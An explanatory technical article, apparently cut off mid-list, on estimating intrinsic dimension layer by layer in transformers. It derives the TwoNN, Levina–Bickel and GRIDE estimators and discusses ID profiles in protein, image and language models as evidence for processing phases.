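# Intrinsic dimension across transformer layers as evidence for processing phases

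## What is the intrinsic dimension of a layer, and why plot it against depth?

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a neural network layer is an estimate of how many independent directions the layer's internal vectors vary in. A layer of a language model may hold vectors of 4,096 numbers each, but their ID is usually in the tens. Researchers estimate the ID at every layer and plot it against the layer's position, which gives a curve called the ID profile. In many transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many models of proteins and images, the profile climbs to a peak and then falls or flattens. Some researchers interpret the peak, or the low stretch after it, as a stage in which the network turns the surface form of its input into something more abstract.

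### How inputs become clouds of points

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. (In a protein model the tokens are amino acids, and in some image models they are colours.) The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

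*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as reading from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adding its result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Its number of entries ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, but stays the same from layer to layer within a model, so a rise or fall in a transformer's ID profile cannot come from the layers getting wider or narrower.

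Estimating a layer's intrinsic dimension requires many inputs. An image classifier produces one activation vector per image at each layer, so N images give a cloud of N points at each layer. But a language model produces one vector for each token in a sentence, so the researcher must choose which vector will represent the whole sentence.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, use the vector at the final position, called the last-token representation. Their models read from left to right, so only the last position has access to the whole input, and the model predicts the next token from it. Feeding in 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens at a time gives 10,000 points in a 4,096-dimensional space at each of 32 layers. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer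 models*, instead average the vectors of all positions (mean pooling). Proteins differ in length, and averaging gives each one a vector of the same size, which makes it possible to measure the distance between any two.

The choice matters because an average smooths over whatever is specific to one position, while a last-token vector may depend a good deal on which word comes last. Either way, a profile describes how a model arranges a particular set of inputs, condensed by a particular method.

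### Ambient, intrinsic and linear dimension

A layer's ambient dimension is the length of its vectors, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe, locally, the cloud of points those vectors form. For example, a loosely rolled sheet of paper hanging in a room has an ambient dimension of three, because locating a point in the room takes three numbers. Its intrinsic dimension is two, because locating a point on the sheet takes only two, one along it and one across it.

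The rolled sheet, or "Swiss roll", is a standard test case that shows how ID depends on the scale of measurement. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Collider Events and Model-Independent Searches in 100 Dimensions*, a 2025 particle-physics paper, examines a roll whose windings are about six units apart. Random noise added to the points fills the gaps and makes the sheet three-dimensional at the finest scale. At a coarser scale, close to the distance between windings, an estimator that counts pairs of points cannot distinguish the roll from a solid cylinder. From far enough away, the roll looks like a single point. Real data also have noise and curvature, so an ID is always an estimate at some scale.

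One exact definition, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, identify as the target of the common estimators, is the pointwise dimension:

$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

Here $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the data distribution that lies within distance $r$ of the point $x$. If the data lie on a flat sheet, doubling a small radius roughly multiplies that share by four; if they fill a solid block, by eight. In general the factor is $2^d$, and the formula recovers $d$.

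Taking the limit requires ever smaller neighbourhoods, and in a sample of 10,000 points these soon contain no other points. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a finite dataset has no intrinsic dimension of its own. One can always draw a contorted curve through all the points and call the data one-dimensional, or treat them as separate dots of dimension zero. The dimension belongs to the set from which the points come, and estimators infer it from the distances between neighbouring points in the sample.

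Principal component analysis (PCA) instead measures linear dimension. It finds the straight directions along which a cloud of points varies most, ranks them, and counts how many are needed to account for a chosen share of the variance, often 90 or 99 per cent. The rolled sheet has a linear dimension of three because no flat plane contains it.

In neural networks, the ID is much smaller than the linear dimension. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, found IDs of the order of 10 in language models, against linear dimensions of the order of 1,000 at the 99 per cent threshold. The linear dimension grew in proportion to the model's width, while the ID hardly changed. The way they built their test sentences may help explain the low ID. They filled 12 slots in a fixed sentence pattern, drawing each word independently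 from a list of 50, which allows an enormous number of sentences but only 12 free choices. When they tied neighbouring slots together in pairs, six free choices remained. A model that had learned the pattern might need only a few coordinates to tell the sentences apart, even if those coordinates curve through many of its 4,096 linear directions.

### The manifold hypothesis

The idea of intrinsic dimension rests on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a smooth surface of much lower dimension (a manifold). Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, give the example of photographs of one object taken under different lighting and from different camera positions. Each photograph may have a million pixels, but only a handful of physical quantities vary, so the photographs lie on a surface with roughly one dimension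 per quantity. They add that PCA works well when data lie near a flat subspace but poorly when the surface is curved.

The manifold hypothesis remains unproven, and for language there is evidence against at least one version of it. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) examined the table of token vectors that supplies the input to a language model's first layer. Around each token, they counted how many others lay within a growing radius. On a smooth surface of limited curvature, a plot of the logarithm of that count against the logarithm of the radius should be a straight line whose slope equals the dimension. In all four models they tested, including GPT-2, many tokens showed significant kinks, and the local dimension varied widely from token to token. This doesn't settle whether the hypothesis holds for the vectors behind ID profiles, since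 a lookup table of single tokens is a different object from a cloud of last-token vectors 15 layers up. But it is a reason not to assume a smooth surface of one fixed dimension at any layer.

### The hump in image classifiers

The practice of plotting ID against depth comes mostly from Ansuini, Laio and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. They studied 14 image classifiers from three families of convolutional network (the dominant design for images at the time), all trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They estimated the ID at a series of layers for pictures from the seven largest categories. In most of the networks, the plot of ID against depth had what they called a "hunchback" shape. In two of the three families, the ID rose to between 100 and 120 within the first 20 to 40 per cent of the depth and then fell steadily.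 The rise was less pronounced in AlexNet, the only member of the third family.

The last hidden layer drew attention because its ID, a purely geometric measure, closely tracked error on unseen images, with a correlation of 0.94 across all 14 networks. The ID ranged from about 12 in the best network to about 25 in the worst. This does not show that compression causes accuracy, because 14 networks from three families is a small sample, and the better networks also differ from the worse ones in depth and design.

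Ansuini and colleagues also ran several controls, and later work on transformers has used the same kinds of test. A network with random, untrained weights had an almost flat ID profile. The PCA curve looked much the same before and after training, so PCA could not distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. In a small network trained on handwritten digits with scrambled labels, which it could only memorise, the ID rose through the second half of the network, where it would normally fall. To check that low IDs were not just estimator error, they built artificial data with the same variances and correlations as one network's last hidden layer but no further structure. The real vectors had a stable ID of about 18, while the estimate for the artificial data was far higher and kept growing with the sample size.

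In one of their experiments, however, a change in the inputs was enough to produce the rising half of the curve. The small digit network had no early rise in its profile. They then brightened each image by a random amount, the same for every pixel, which stretched the input cloud along one direction and lowered its estimated ID from about 13 to about 3. Trained on these images, the network still classified about 98 per cent of digits correctly, but its profile now had a hump. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that early layers remove strong but irrelevant variation such as brightness, and that the dimension rises as they do so.

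The general shape has held up in image classifiers. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) reports a rise and fall in four of the same classic networks with each of three estimators, but warns that the early peak may be partly inflated.

A classifier's last layer has to output the category, so its most abstract information should be at the end. Most large transformers learn by filling in or continuing their own input, so their last layers have to return to details such as the exact next word. Valeriani and colleagues therefore expected the richest representation to be in the middle, and hoped the ID profile would show where without using labels. They found an early peak in ID in protein and image transformers, and Cheng and colleagues found an early peak in five language models too. More recently, *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*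 (2026), an engineering paper on how to distribute capacity across a language model's layers, used thresholds on the profile to separate shallow layers from deeper ones.

### From a curve to phases

Getting from such a curve to a claim about how a model works takes four steps, which papers often run together:

1. The ID profile has a definite shape, with a peak and then a fall or a flat stretch.
2. The shape is a property of the model.
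3. The turning points of the curve coincide with changes in what the layers encode.
4. The layers therefore form distinct phases of processing.

The shape of the curve counts as definite only if it recurs with fresh samples of inputs, with different estimators and across a reasonable range of neighbourhood sizes. Common estimators underestimate high dimensions. This does little harm if it affects every layer equally, because the peak stays in the same place, but an error that changes with depth can move a peak or create one.

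It is harder to establish whether the shape belongs to the model, because every profile depends on both the model and the inputs. Comparing trained and untrained networks on the same inputs is a good start. The brightness experiment shows why one must also vary the inputs while holding the model fixed. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) give an example from language in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. In one 8-billion-parameter model, texts cut off at a noun had a higher ID than texts cut off at a preposition at nearly every layer. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different final words, while the preposition sample contained about 43. When both samples had 25 different final words, with 400 examples of each word, the preposition texts had the higher ID.

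Any claim about what layers encode needs a measure that is independent of the ID. The usual one is a probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's vectors to test whether it can recover, say, the tense of a sentence. Changes in that measure also have to match changes in the ID fairly closely in depth, because many things change in the first half of a 32-layer network, and a broad peak will overlap with many of them by accident. The two best-known transformer studies also disagree about where abstract processing occurs, with Cheng and colleagues placing it at the peak and Valeriani and colleagues placing it in the low region after the peak.

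A smooth hump in the curve would appear even without distinct phases if every layer did a little of everything in slowly changing proportions. Evidence for phases would be several unrelated measures shifting at the same few layers, or interventions on those layers that disrupt one kind of processing and spare others. The interpretation also depends on whether the plotted values measure true intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension of a representation cannot rise from one layer to the next. If so, the rising part of the curve must reflect something else. The curve could still be a good marker of where one phase ends and another begins, but it could not support the stronger claim by Valeriani and colleagues that a transformer first expands its data into a space of high intrinsic dimension and then compresses it.

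## How do nearest-neighbour estimators turn distances into a dimension?

Most ID profiles come from one of three estimators: TwoNN, the Levina–Bickel maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) or GRIDE. All three use the fact that the volume of a ball in $d$-dimensional space grows as its radius to the power $d$. Doubling the radius of a 20-dimensional ball, for example, multiplies its volume by about a million. If points are spread evenly through the space, the number inside the ball grows by the same factor, so $d$ can be estimated from the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours.

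Suppose there are $\rho$ points per unit of volume around some point, and let $r_k$ be the distance from it to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The ball that reaches out to that neighbour contains about $k$ points, so

$$k \approx \rho\,\omega_d\, r_k^d$$

where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. One such equation cannot give $d$, because $\rho$ is unknown as well, and short distances may only mean that the data are crowded there. With two neighbours, the density cancels. Dividing the equation for the $2k$-th neighbour by the equation for the $k$-th leaves

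$$2 \approx \left(\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k}\right)^d$$

To take in twice as many points, the radius around a point has to grow by about 41 per cent in two dimensions but only 3.5 per cent in 20. The ratio of distances from a single point to its neighbours is only a rough guide to the dimension, because neighbours fall at random. The estimators model the probability distribution of these ratios so that they can combine thousands of them.

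### TwoNN

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, use the smallest possible neighbourhood, a point's first and second nearest neighbours. Their derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that the density is constant around the point, at least as far as its second neighbour. Treat the other points as a Poisson process, which means that they fall at random at an average rate of $\rho$ per unit of volume, and that the counts in separate regions are independent.
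2. The first neighbour, at distance $r_1$, marks off a ball of volume $v_1 = \omega_d r_1^d$. The second, at distance $r_2$, adds a shell of volume $v_2 = \omega_d (r_2^d - r_1^d)$. In a Poisson process, these volumes behave like the waiting times between random events: each is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with rate $\rho$.
3. Write $\mu = r_2/r_1$ for the ratio of the distances. Then $v_2/v_1 = \mu^d - 1$. The ratio of two independent exponential draws with the same rate exceeds any number $t$ with probability $1/(1+t)$, whatever the rate, so $\rho$ drops out.
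4. Setting $t = m^d - 1$ gives the probability that $\mu$ exceeds $m$:

$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad m \ge 1$$

This is a Pareto distribution with shape parameter $d$ and density $f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-d-1}$. It follows because, once the position of the second neighbour is known, the first is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it falls within the smaller radius $r_2/m$ is therefore the ratio of the two volumes, $m^{-d}$.

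The logarithm of a Pareto variable of this kind has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The average log ratio over all $N$ points should therefore be close to $1/d$, and turning it upside down gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable:

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i}$$

*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) uses $N-1$ in the numerator, which removes a slight upward bias. The difference is negligible for 10,000 points.

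Facco and colleagues themselves fitted a line. If $F(\mu)$ is the share of ratios no larger than $\mu$, the Pareto law gives

$$-\log\bigl(1 - F(\mu)\bigr) = d \log \mu$$

The estimator sorts the ratios $\mu$, sets $F$ to $i/N$ for the $i$-th smallest, plots $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log \mu$, and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope of that line is the estimate of $d$.

The regression version makes it easy to leave out the largest ratios, which often come from isolated points where the density is far from constant. In one test, Facco and colleagues drew 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with heavy tails, so a few points lay very far from the rest. The line fitted to all the ratios had a slope of about 6, which rose to about 22 after they discarded the largest 10 per cent. Discarding the same share hardly changed the estimate for points spread evenly through a 14-dimensional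 cube (14.1 before, 13.9 after), and they adopted this cut as standard.

Both versions also treat the ratios from different points as independent, which is not strictly true because two nearby points can share a neighbour. Denti and colleagues found that this caused a small but consistent bias in simulations, which faded when they used more distant neighbours.

### A worked example

By the Pareto law, half of all TwoNN ratios should lie below $2^{1/d}$. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) uses this as a shortcut to estimate the dimension as $\hat d = \log 2 / \log \mu_{\text{med}}$, where $\mu_{\text{med}}$ is the median ratio. The median is about 1.414 at $d = 2$, 1.035 at $d = 20$ and 1.023 at $d = 30$. A typical point's second neighbour is therefore about 3.5 per cent farther away than its first in a layer with an ID of 20, and about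 2.3 per cent farther in a layer with an ID of 30.

Five made-up ratios are enough to follow the arithmetic:

| Ratio $\mu$ | $\log \mu$ | Share of ratios up to here, $F$ | $-\log(1-F)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.010 | 0.0100 | 0.2 | 0.223 |
| 1.020 | 0.0198 | 0.4 | 0.511 |
| 1.035 | 0.0344 | 0.6 | 0.916 |
| 1.060 | 0.0583 | 0.8 | 1.609 |
| 1.130 | 0.1222 | 1.0 | infinite |

The logs sum to about 0.2446, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 5/0.2446, or about 20.4. The bias-corrected formula, which has 4 in the numerator, gives about 16.4. The median ratio of 1.035 gives about 20.1. A line through the origin, fitted to the first four points, has a slope of about 27. The methods disagree because five ratios are far too few, and because the largest one contributes half of the sum. If the largest ratio were 1.20 instead of 1.13, the maximum likelihood estimate would fall from 20.4 to 16.4.

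With 10,000 independent ratios, the 95 per cent confidence interval around an estimate of 20 extends only about 0.4 either way, so random error won't hide the difference between an ID of 20 and one of 30. Systematic error is a greater worry, because anything that stretches the ratios at one layer by about 1 per cent, such as uneven density, can lower the estimate from 30 to 20. A larger sample from the same uneven cloud won't necessarily remove this error.

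### The Levina–Bickel estimator

TwoNN takes one ratio from each point. The older MLE, from Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, takes $k-1$ of them. It starts from the same Poisson model. As a sphere around the point $x$ expands, it meets new points at a rate proportional to its surface area, $\rho\,\omega_d\, d\, t^{d-1}$ at radius $t$. Levina and Bickel write down the likelihood of the distances at which the sphere meets its neighbours, and solve for the $d$ that maximises it:

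$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k} \bigl(\log r_k(x) - \log r_j(x)\bigr)}$$

Here the $k$-th neighbour is the farthest one used. The formula rests on the same reasoning as TwoNN. Given the position of the $k$-th neighbour, the nearer ones lie at random inside the ball centred on the point with that neighbour on its surface, so each log ratio has mean $1/d$. The formula averages the log ratios and inverts the result to estimate $d$.

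This gives a separate estimate at each point, and there are two ways to combine them. Levina and Bickel take the ordinary average over all points. MacKay and Ghahramani, in a 2005 comment on their paper, proposed averaging the inverses and then inverting the result:

$$\hat d_k = \frac{n\,(k-1)}{\sum_{i\le n}\,\sum_{j<k} \bigl(\log r_k(x_i) - \log r_j(x_i)\bigr)}$$

This estimator pools the log ratios of all $n$ points and then inverts the result, as maximum likelihood requires if every point shares the same $d$. At $k = 2$ it reduces exactly to the TwoNN formula.

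The choice makes a large difference when $k$ is small. In the five-ratio example, the local estimates at $k = 2$ are about 100, 50, 29, 17 and 8. Their ordinary average is 41, twice the pooled estimate of 20.4. A point whose two neighbours are almost equally far away has a very large local estimate, and an ordinary average gives it full weight. Under the distribution that Levina and Bickel derive, the local estimate is too high on average by a factor of $(k-1)/(k-2)$, which is 2 at $k = 3$ but only about 1.06 at $k = 20$. They note that dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ corrects this bias. In their experiments, they averaged the results for $k$ from 10 to 20, where the bias is modest.

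Researchers still use both kinds of average. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025), which studies 28 language models, reports both. To reproduce an MLE profile, a reader therefore needs to know $k$ and the averaging method.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tested the pooled version on complicated data whose dimension has a known upper limit. They generated pictures of one breed of dog with a model that turns a list of 128 numbers into an image, fixing all but 10 of the numbers and varying the rest at random. The pictures could therefore have at most 10 dimensions, however many pixels they contained. The estimates settled around 10, which is good evidence that the method works on a curved surface in a very large ambient space. But 10 is far below the peaks of 100 or more that Ansuini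 and colleagues reported in image classifiers, and the estimators become less accurate as the dimension rises.

### GRIDE

GRIDE (Generalized Ratios Intrinsic Dimension Estimator) is Denti and colleagues' extension of TwoNN to larger neighbourhoods. It still uses one ratio of neighbour distances per point, but the two neighbours can have any rank. The version that most transformer studies use compares the distances to the $2k$-th and $k$-th neighbours. Here $k$ is the rank of the nearer neighbour, whereas in the MLE it is the rank of the farthest.

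The derivation repeats the shell argument with more shells. The ball out to the $k$-th neighbour is made up of $k$ exponential volumes, and the shell between the $k$-th and the $2k$-th contains $k$ more. If $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$, the volume of the outer shell divided by that of the inner ball is again $\mu^d - 1$. Working out the distribution of that quotient gives the density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\;\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}}, \qquad \mu > 1$$

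where $B(k,k) = \frac{((k-1)!)^2}{(2k-1)!}$ is a constant (a value of the beta function) that makes the probabilities add up to one. At $k = 1$ the formula becomes the Pareto density of TwoNN.

Under this density, the inner ball's share of the outer ball's volume, $\mu^{-d}$, is distributed symmetrically about one half. The median of the distance ratio $\mu$ is therefore $2^{1/d}$ for every $k$, which matches the rough calculation with two neighbours. Raising $k$ narrows the scatter around the median, so each ratio becomes more informative about $d$, as long as the density is constant out to the $2k$-th neighbour.

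To find $d$, one multiplies the densities of all $N$ observed ratios, takes the logarithm and looks for the maximum. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{d} + (k-1)\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mu_i^d \log \mu_i}{\mu_i^d - 1} - (2k-1)\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i = 0$$

At $k = 1$ the middle term vanishes and the solution is the TwoNN estimate. For larger $k$ no formula gives $d$ directly, but the log-likelihood curve has a single maximum, which a computer can find quickly. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) uses bisection, which starts with $d$ between 0.001 and 1,000 and repeatedly halves the interval, keeping the half in which the derivative changes sign. The sharpness of the curve at its maximum gives a confidence interval.

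### Why the estimate changes with neighbourhood size

If data lay on a flat surface with even density, all three estimators would give about the same answer at any neighbourhood size. Real data depart from these conditions differently at different scales, so the answer can depend on the estimator and the neighbourhood size.

At small scales, the main problem is noise. Small irrelevant variations push points off the surface in many directions, and neighbours that are closer together than the size of those variations spread out in all the noisy directions. For example, Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a spiral in three-dimensional space from a single random number per point, so the true dimension was 1. After they added a little noise to each coordinate, TwoNN estimated the dimension as 2.99.

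More data can make this worse, because it brings the neighbours closer together. Levina and Bickel squeezed a five-dimensional cloud of points until it was almost a line. A sample of 100 points looked like a line, but a sample of 2,000 filled out the space around it.

The assumption of constant density fails at large scales. If the density falls away from the centre of the ball, enlarging the ball adds fewer points than the added volume would suggest, and the estimate comes out too low. The same happens when the ball reaches past the edge of the cloud. Curvature can raise the estimate, as when a ball on the Swiss roll reaches the next winding and takes in extra points. For a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which is densest in the middle, Levina and Bickel's estimate was near 5 at $k = 10$ and fell gradually as $k$ grew. The shortfall was smaller in larger samples and greater in higher dimensions.

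In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away. If 10,000 points are spread evenly through a square, a smaller square that holds one point on average has sides 1 per cent as long. With the same number of points in a 20-dimensional cube, the smaller cube's sides are 63 per cent as long. An estimator that assumes constant density around each point therefore assumes it across much of the dataset, which is one reason why estimators tend to underestimate high dimensions.

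A smaller neighbourhood is more likely to have constant density, but it makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. To balance these effects, *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) chooses a separate neighbourhood size for each point, but most work on transformers uses one size for all the points in a layer.

### Looking for a stable range

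The usual remedy is to compute the ID at many scales and look for a range over which it hardly changes. The reasoning is that noise should affect only the smaller neighbourhoods, and curvature and uneven density mainly the larger ones. If there is a range in between where neither matters much, the curve of estimated ID against scale should be flat there. (This flat stretch is a different thing from the plateau in a protein model's ID profile, where the horizontal axis is depth.)

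Facco and colleagues change the scale by thinning the data. They draw random subsets of decreasing size, which pushes the remaining points farther apart, and apply TwoNN to each. In one test they placed 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was steady at 2, the plane's true dimension, for subsets of about 1,000 points. It rose for larger subsets, because neighbours were then close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them. It fell towards 1 for very small subsets, since any two points lie on a line.

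GRIDE keeps the whole dataset and raises $k$, usually by doubling it (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so every estimate uses all the points. In one of Denti and colleagues' tests, thinning had left subsets of only 12 points at a scale where GRIDE still used 50,000. Raising $k$ also helps because distances to more remote neighbours vary less from point to point. In a thinned sample, some pairs of neighbours still happen to lie within the noise, and their ratios pull the estimate up. Doimo compared the two methods on 20,000 points along a noisy spiral. With GRIDE, the evidence favoured one dimension over two once the average distance between neighbours reached about three times the size of the noise, whereas with thinning it still favoured two at four times.

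An experiment also gives some support for the factor of two between the ranks. On a noisy two-dimensional cloud, Denti and colleagues compared estimates that divide the distance to the $2k$-th, $20k$-th or $50k$-th neighbour by the distance to the $k$-th. All three estimates eventually settled near 2, but the one using the $2k$-th neighbour did so at the smallest scale and so had the widest stable range.

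Results on real data are less clear. Facco and colleagues found a stable range at 3.5 for pictures of a face that varied in lighting and pose, whose accepted dimension is 3. For 1,032 handwritten 2s, the estimate was steady at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images but higher for the full set, which is consistent with noise inflating it. For simulated configurations of a small RNA molecule, the estimate kept rising slowly as they added data, up to the full 9,512 configurations. A larger neighbourhood also does not always lower the estimate. Pope and colleagues' MLE for the ImageNet photographs was 26 at $k = 3$, but 43 at both $k = 10$ and $k = 20$.

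For an ID profile, the search for a suitable $k$ has to cover every layer. Cheng and colleagues plotted GRIDE estimates against $k$ for each combination of model, corpus and layer, and picked a value from the flat part of the curve by eye. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also picks $k$ from a stable range and lists the chosen values by model. Valeriani and colleagues used TwoNN and checked the constant-density assumption separately.

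The same $k$ can correspond to different scales relative to the noise at different layers. If a layer only multiplied all its vectors by a constant, the distance ratios and the ID would stay the same. But layers also rearrange the points, and they may shrink some directions of variation while stretching others. The $k$-th neighbour may then lie within the noise at one layer and well outside it at the next, which would change the estimated ID between layers even if the number of important directions stayed the same.

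## What do the profiles look like in protein and image transformers?

The work on transformers begins with Valeriani and colleagues, who compared ESM-2, a family of protein models, with Image GPT (iGPT), a family of image models. The two families have very similar architectures but learn different tasks. ESM-2 learns by masked language modelling, which means predicting hidden amino acids in a sequence from the visible ones. iGPT treats an image as a single row of pixels and predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Neither task uses labels, so anything the models learn about protein families or image categories is a by-product.

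| Model | Parameters | Blocks | Vector length | ID at the first peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 small | 35 million | 12 | 480 | about 20 |
| ESM-2 medium | 650 million | 33 | 1,280 | about 25 |
| ESM-2 large | 3 billion | 36 | 2,560 | about 32 |
| iGPT-S | 76 million | 24 | 512 | about 25 |
| iGPT-M | 455 million | 36 | 1,024 | about 28 |
| iGPT-L | 1.4 billion | 48 | 1,536 | about 32 |

The protein profiles come from 25,299 sequences in the ProteinNet dataset, and the image profiles come from 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 categories. The TwoNN estimates use a quarter of the mean-pooled points, a scale at which they were fairly stable.

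### Proteins: a peak, a plateau and a final ascent

In all three ESM-2 models, the ID rose quickly to its peak and fell back within roughly the first third of the network. It then stayed between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers. In the last layers, it rose back towards its input value.

The peak was higher in larger models, but the plateau was not, even though the largest model's vectors are more than five times as long as the smallest model's. This suggests that the plateau value depends more on the proteins than on the network. Valeriani and colleagues compare the plateau value with a 2019 estimate of 6 to 12, which Elena Facco and others made from distances between aligned protein sequences. They take the agreement as a sign that the plateau captures how much evolution has varied these sequences. But the agreement is loose, because the two ranges overlap only between 6 and 7.

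The same three-part shape appeared in four other protein models (ESM-1b, ESM-1v, ProtBert and ProtT5), which differ in architecture and training database, so the shape is not specific to ESM-2. But all four, like ESM-2, learn by restoring hidden amino acids, so we can't infer from them whether a protein model that predicts the next amino acid would have the same profile.

### Images: a shallower dip and a second peak

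The image models also had an early peak, but it was far lower than the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues found in many convolutional classifiers. Valeriani and colleagues attribute part of the difference to layer size, since a convolutional layer can hold between ten thousand and a million numbers. Averaging over positions also lowers the ID. When they applied this averaging to a convolutional network, the estimates dropped, most of all in the early layers, but the curve still rose and fell. This suggests that averaging preserves the shape of the profiles, although they did not run this test on a transformer.

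After the peak, the ID fell to a minimum of about 22 about 40% of the way through the network. This is three or four times as high as the protein plateau, but within the range that Ansuini and colleagues found in the last hidden layers of classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. In iGPT-M and iGPT-L, the ID then rose gradually to a second, shallower peak near the end of the network before dropping again. iGPT-S had only one peak.

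The protein curves therefore end with a rise and the image curves with a fall. In both cases the ID at the output is close to the ID at the input, as expected of models that have to reproduce details of their input. For images, the input value depends partly on incidental properties such as how much the brightness varies and how far the pictures have been shrunk (iGPT reduces photographs to between 32 and 64 pixels on a side). Valeriani and colleagues conclude that the ID in the middle of a network may be higher or lower than at the ends, and that only the middle value reflects the content of the data.

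### Evidence that the layers form phases

To check whether the turning points of the curve correspond to changes in the representation, Valeriani and colleagues measured the neighbourhood overlap between layers. For layers $l$ and $m$ it is

$$\chi_k^{l,m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\left|\mathcal{N}_k^l(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_k^m(i)\right|}{k}$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k^l(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ at layer $l$. A score of 1 means that every input keeps all its neighbours, and a score of 0 means that it keeps none.

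In the first 40 per cent of the ESM-2 layers, the overlap between one layer and the next was about 0.5, so a typical protein changed half of its neighbours at every step. On the plateau, the overlap was above 0.9 in the two larger models. It dropped again in the final layers. The image models showed the same pattern less sharply, with an overlap of about 0.7 around the first peak and about 0.9 after it. This matters because the ID does not determine the overlap. Points could change neighbours while the dimension stayed the same, or keep most of their neighbours while it changed.

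A second version of the measure replaces one of the layers with a set of labels and gives the share of an input's nearest neighbours that have the same label. For proteins, the labels concerned remote homology. Two proteins are remote homologs if they descend from a common ancestor and still fold into similar structures, although their amino acid sequences have become very different. The SCOPe database groups such proteins into superfamilies, and the closer relatives within each superfamily into families. Valeriani and colleagues took 10,256 sequences from 288 superfamilies and looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each sequence. They left out neighbours from the same family so that only distant relatives could raise the score.

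At the input, the neighbours carried no information about homology. The homology score rose smoothly through the peak, reached about 0.8 on the plateau and fell to 0.4 at the last hidden layer. For images, the share of neighbours from the same ImageNet category was highest at about 0.4 of the depth, where the two larger models had their ID minimum. At that depth the share was 0.15 for the smallest model, 0.27 for the medium one and 0.35 for the largest, compared with about 0.003 for neighbours picked at random from 300 equally sized categories.

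This is the best evidence in the paper for linking the ID to content, because the ID is computed without any labels. However, the homology score rose gradually, and much of the rise took place within the ID peak. The protein results are therefore equally consistent with a steady build-up that levels off and with a switch from one kind of processing to another. The ID and the homology score were also measured on different datasets, ProteinNet and SCOPe respectively.

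The homology result can be used to improve searches for related proteins. *Nearest neighbor search on embeddings rapidly identifies distant protein relations* describes a method that finds a protein's relatives by averaging its ProtT5 vectors from the last hidden layer and looking for the closest match. Valeriani and colleagues repeated this kind of search with a plateau layer instead and improved its accuracy by about 6 per cent, without further training. The gain is much smaller than the earlier difference between 0.4 and 0.8, perhaps because a search succeeds if the single nearest protein is a relative, whereas the earlier score counted ten neighbours.

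They also tracked how the profiles changed during training. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the early peak was already present after 10,000 training steps, while the rest of the curve still resembled that of an untrained network. The plateau dropped mainly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, as the intrinsic dimension in the last layers began to rise towards its input value. By the end of training, at 500,000 steps, the peak had grown slightly and the plateau had dropped a little further. In iGPT-L, the curve was flat before training, then developed the first peak, and later the minimum and the second peak.

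The different timing suggests that training produces the peak and the plateau separately. Valeriani and colleagues link the drop in the plateau to the appearance of semantic information, but their homology scores come from fully trained models, so they do not show that the two developed together during training.

### The autoencoder interpretation

Valeriani and colleagues compare these transformers to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The first half of an autoencoder (the encoder) has to compress the input into a short code, and the second half (the decoder) reconstructs the input from that code. In their account, a transformer works in three phases:

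1. The early layers expand the data into a space of high intrinsic dimension. This resembles kernel methods in machine learning, which add non-linear combinations of the original features so that categories become easier to separate.
2. The next layers compress the data into a representation with few dimensions, in which inputs with similar meaning lie close together.
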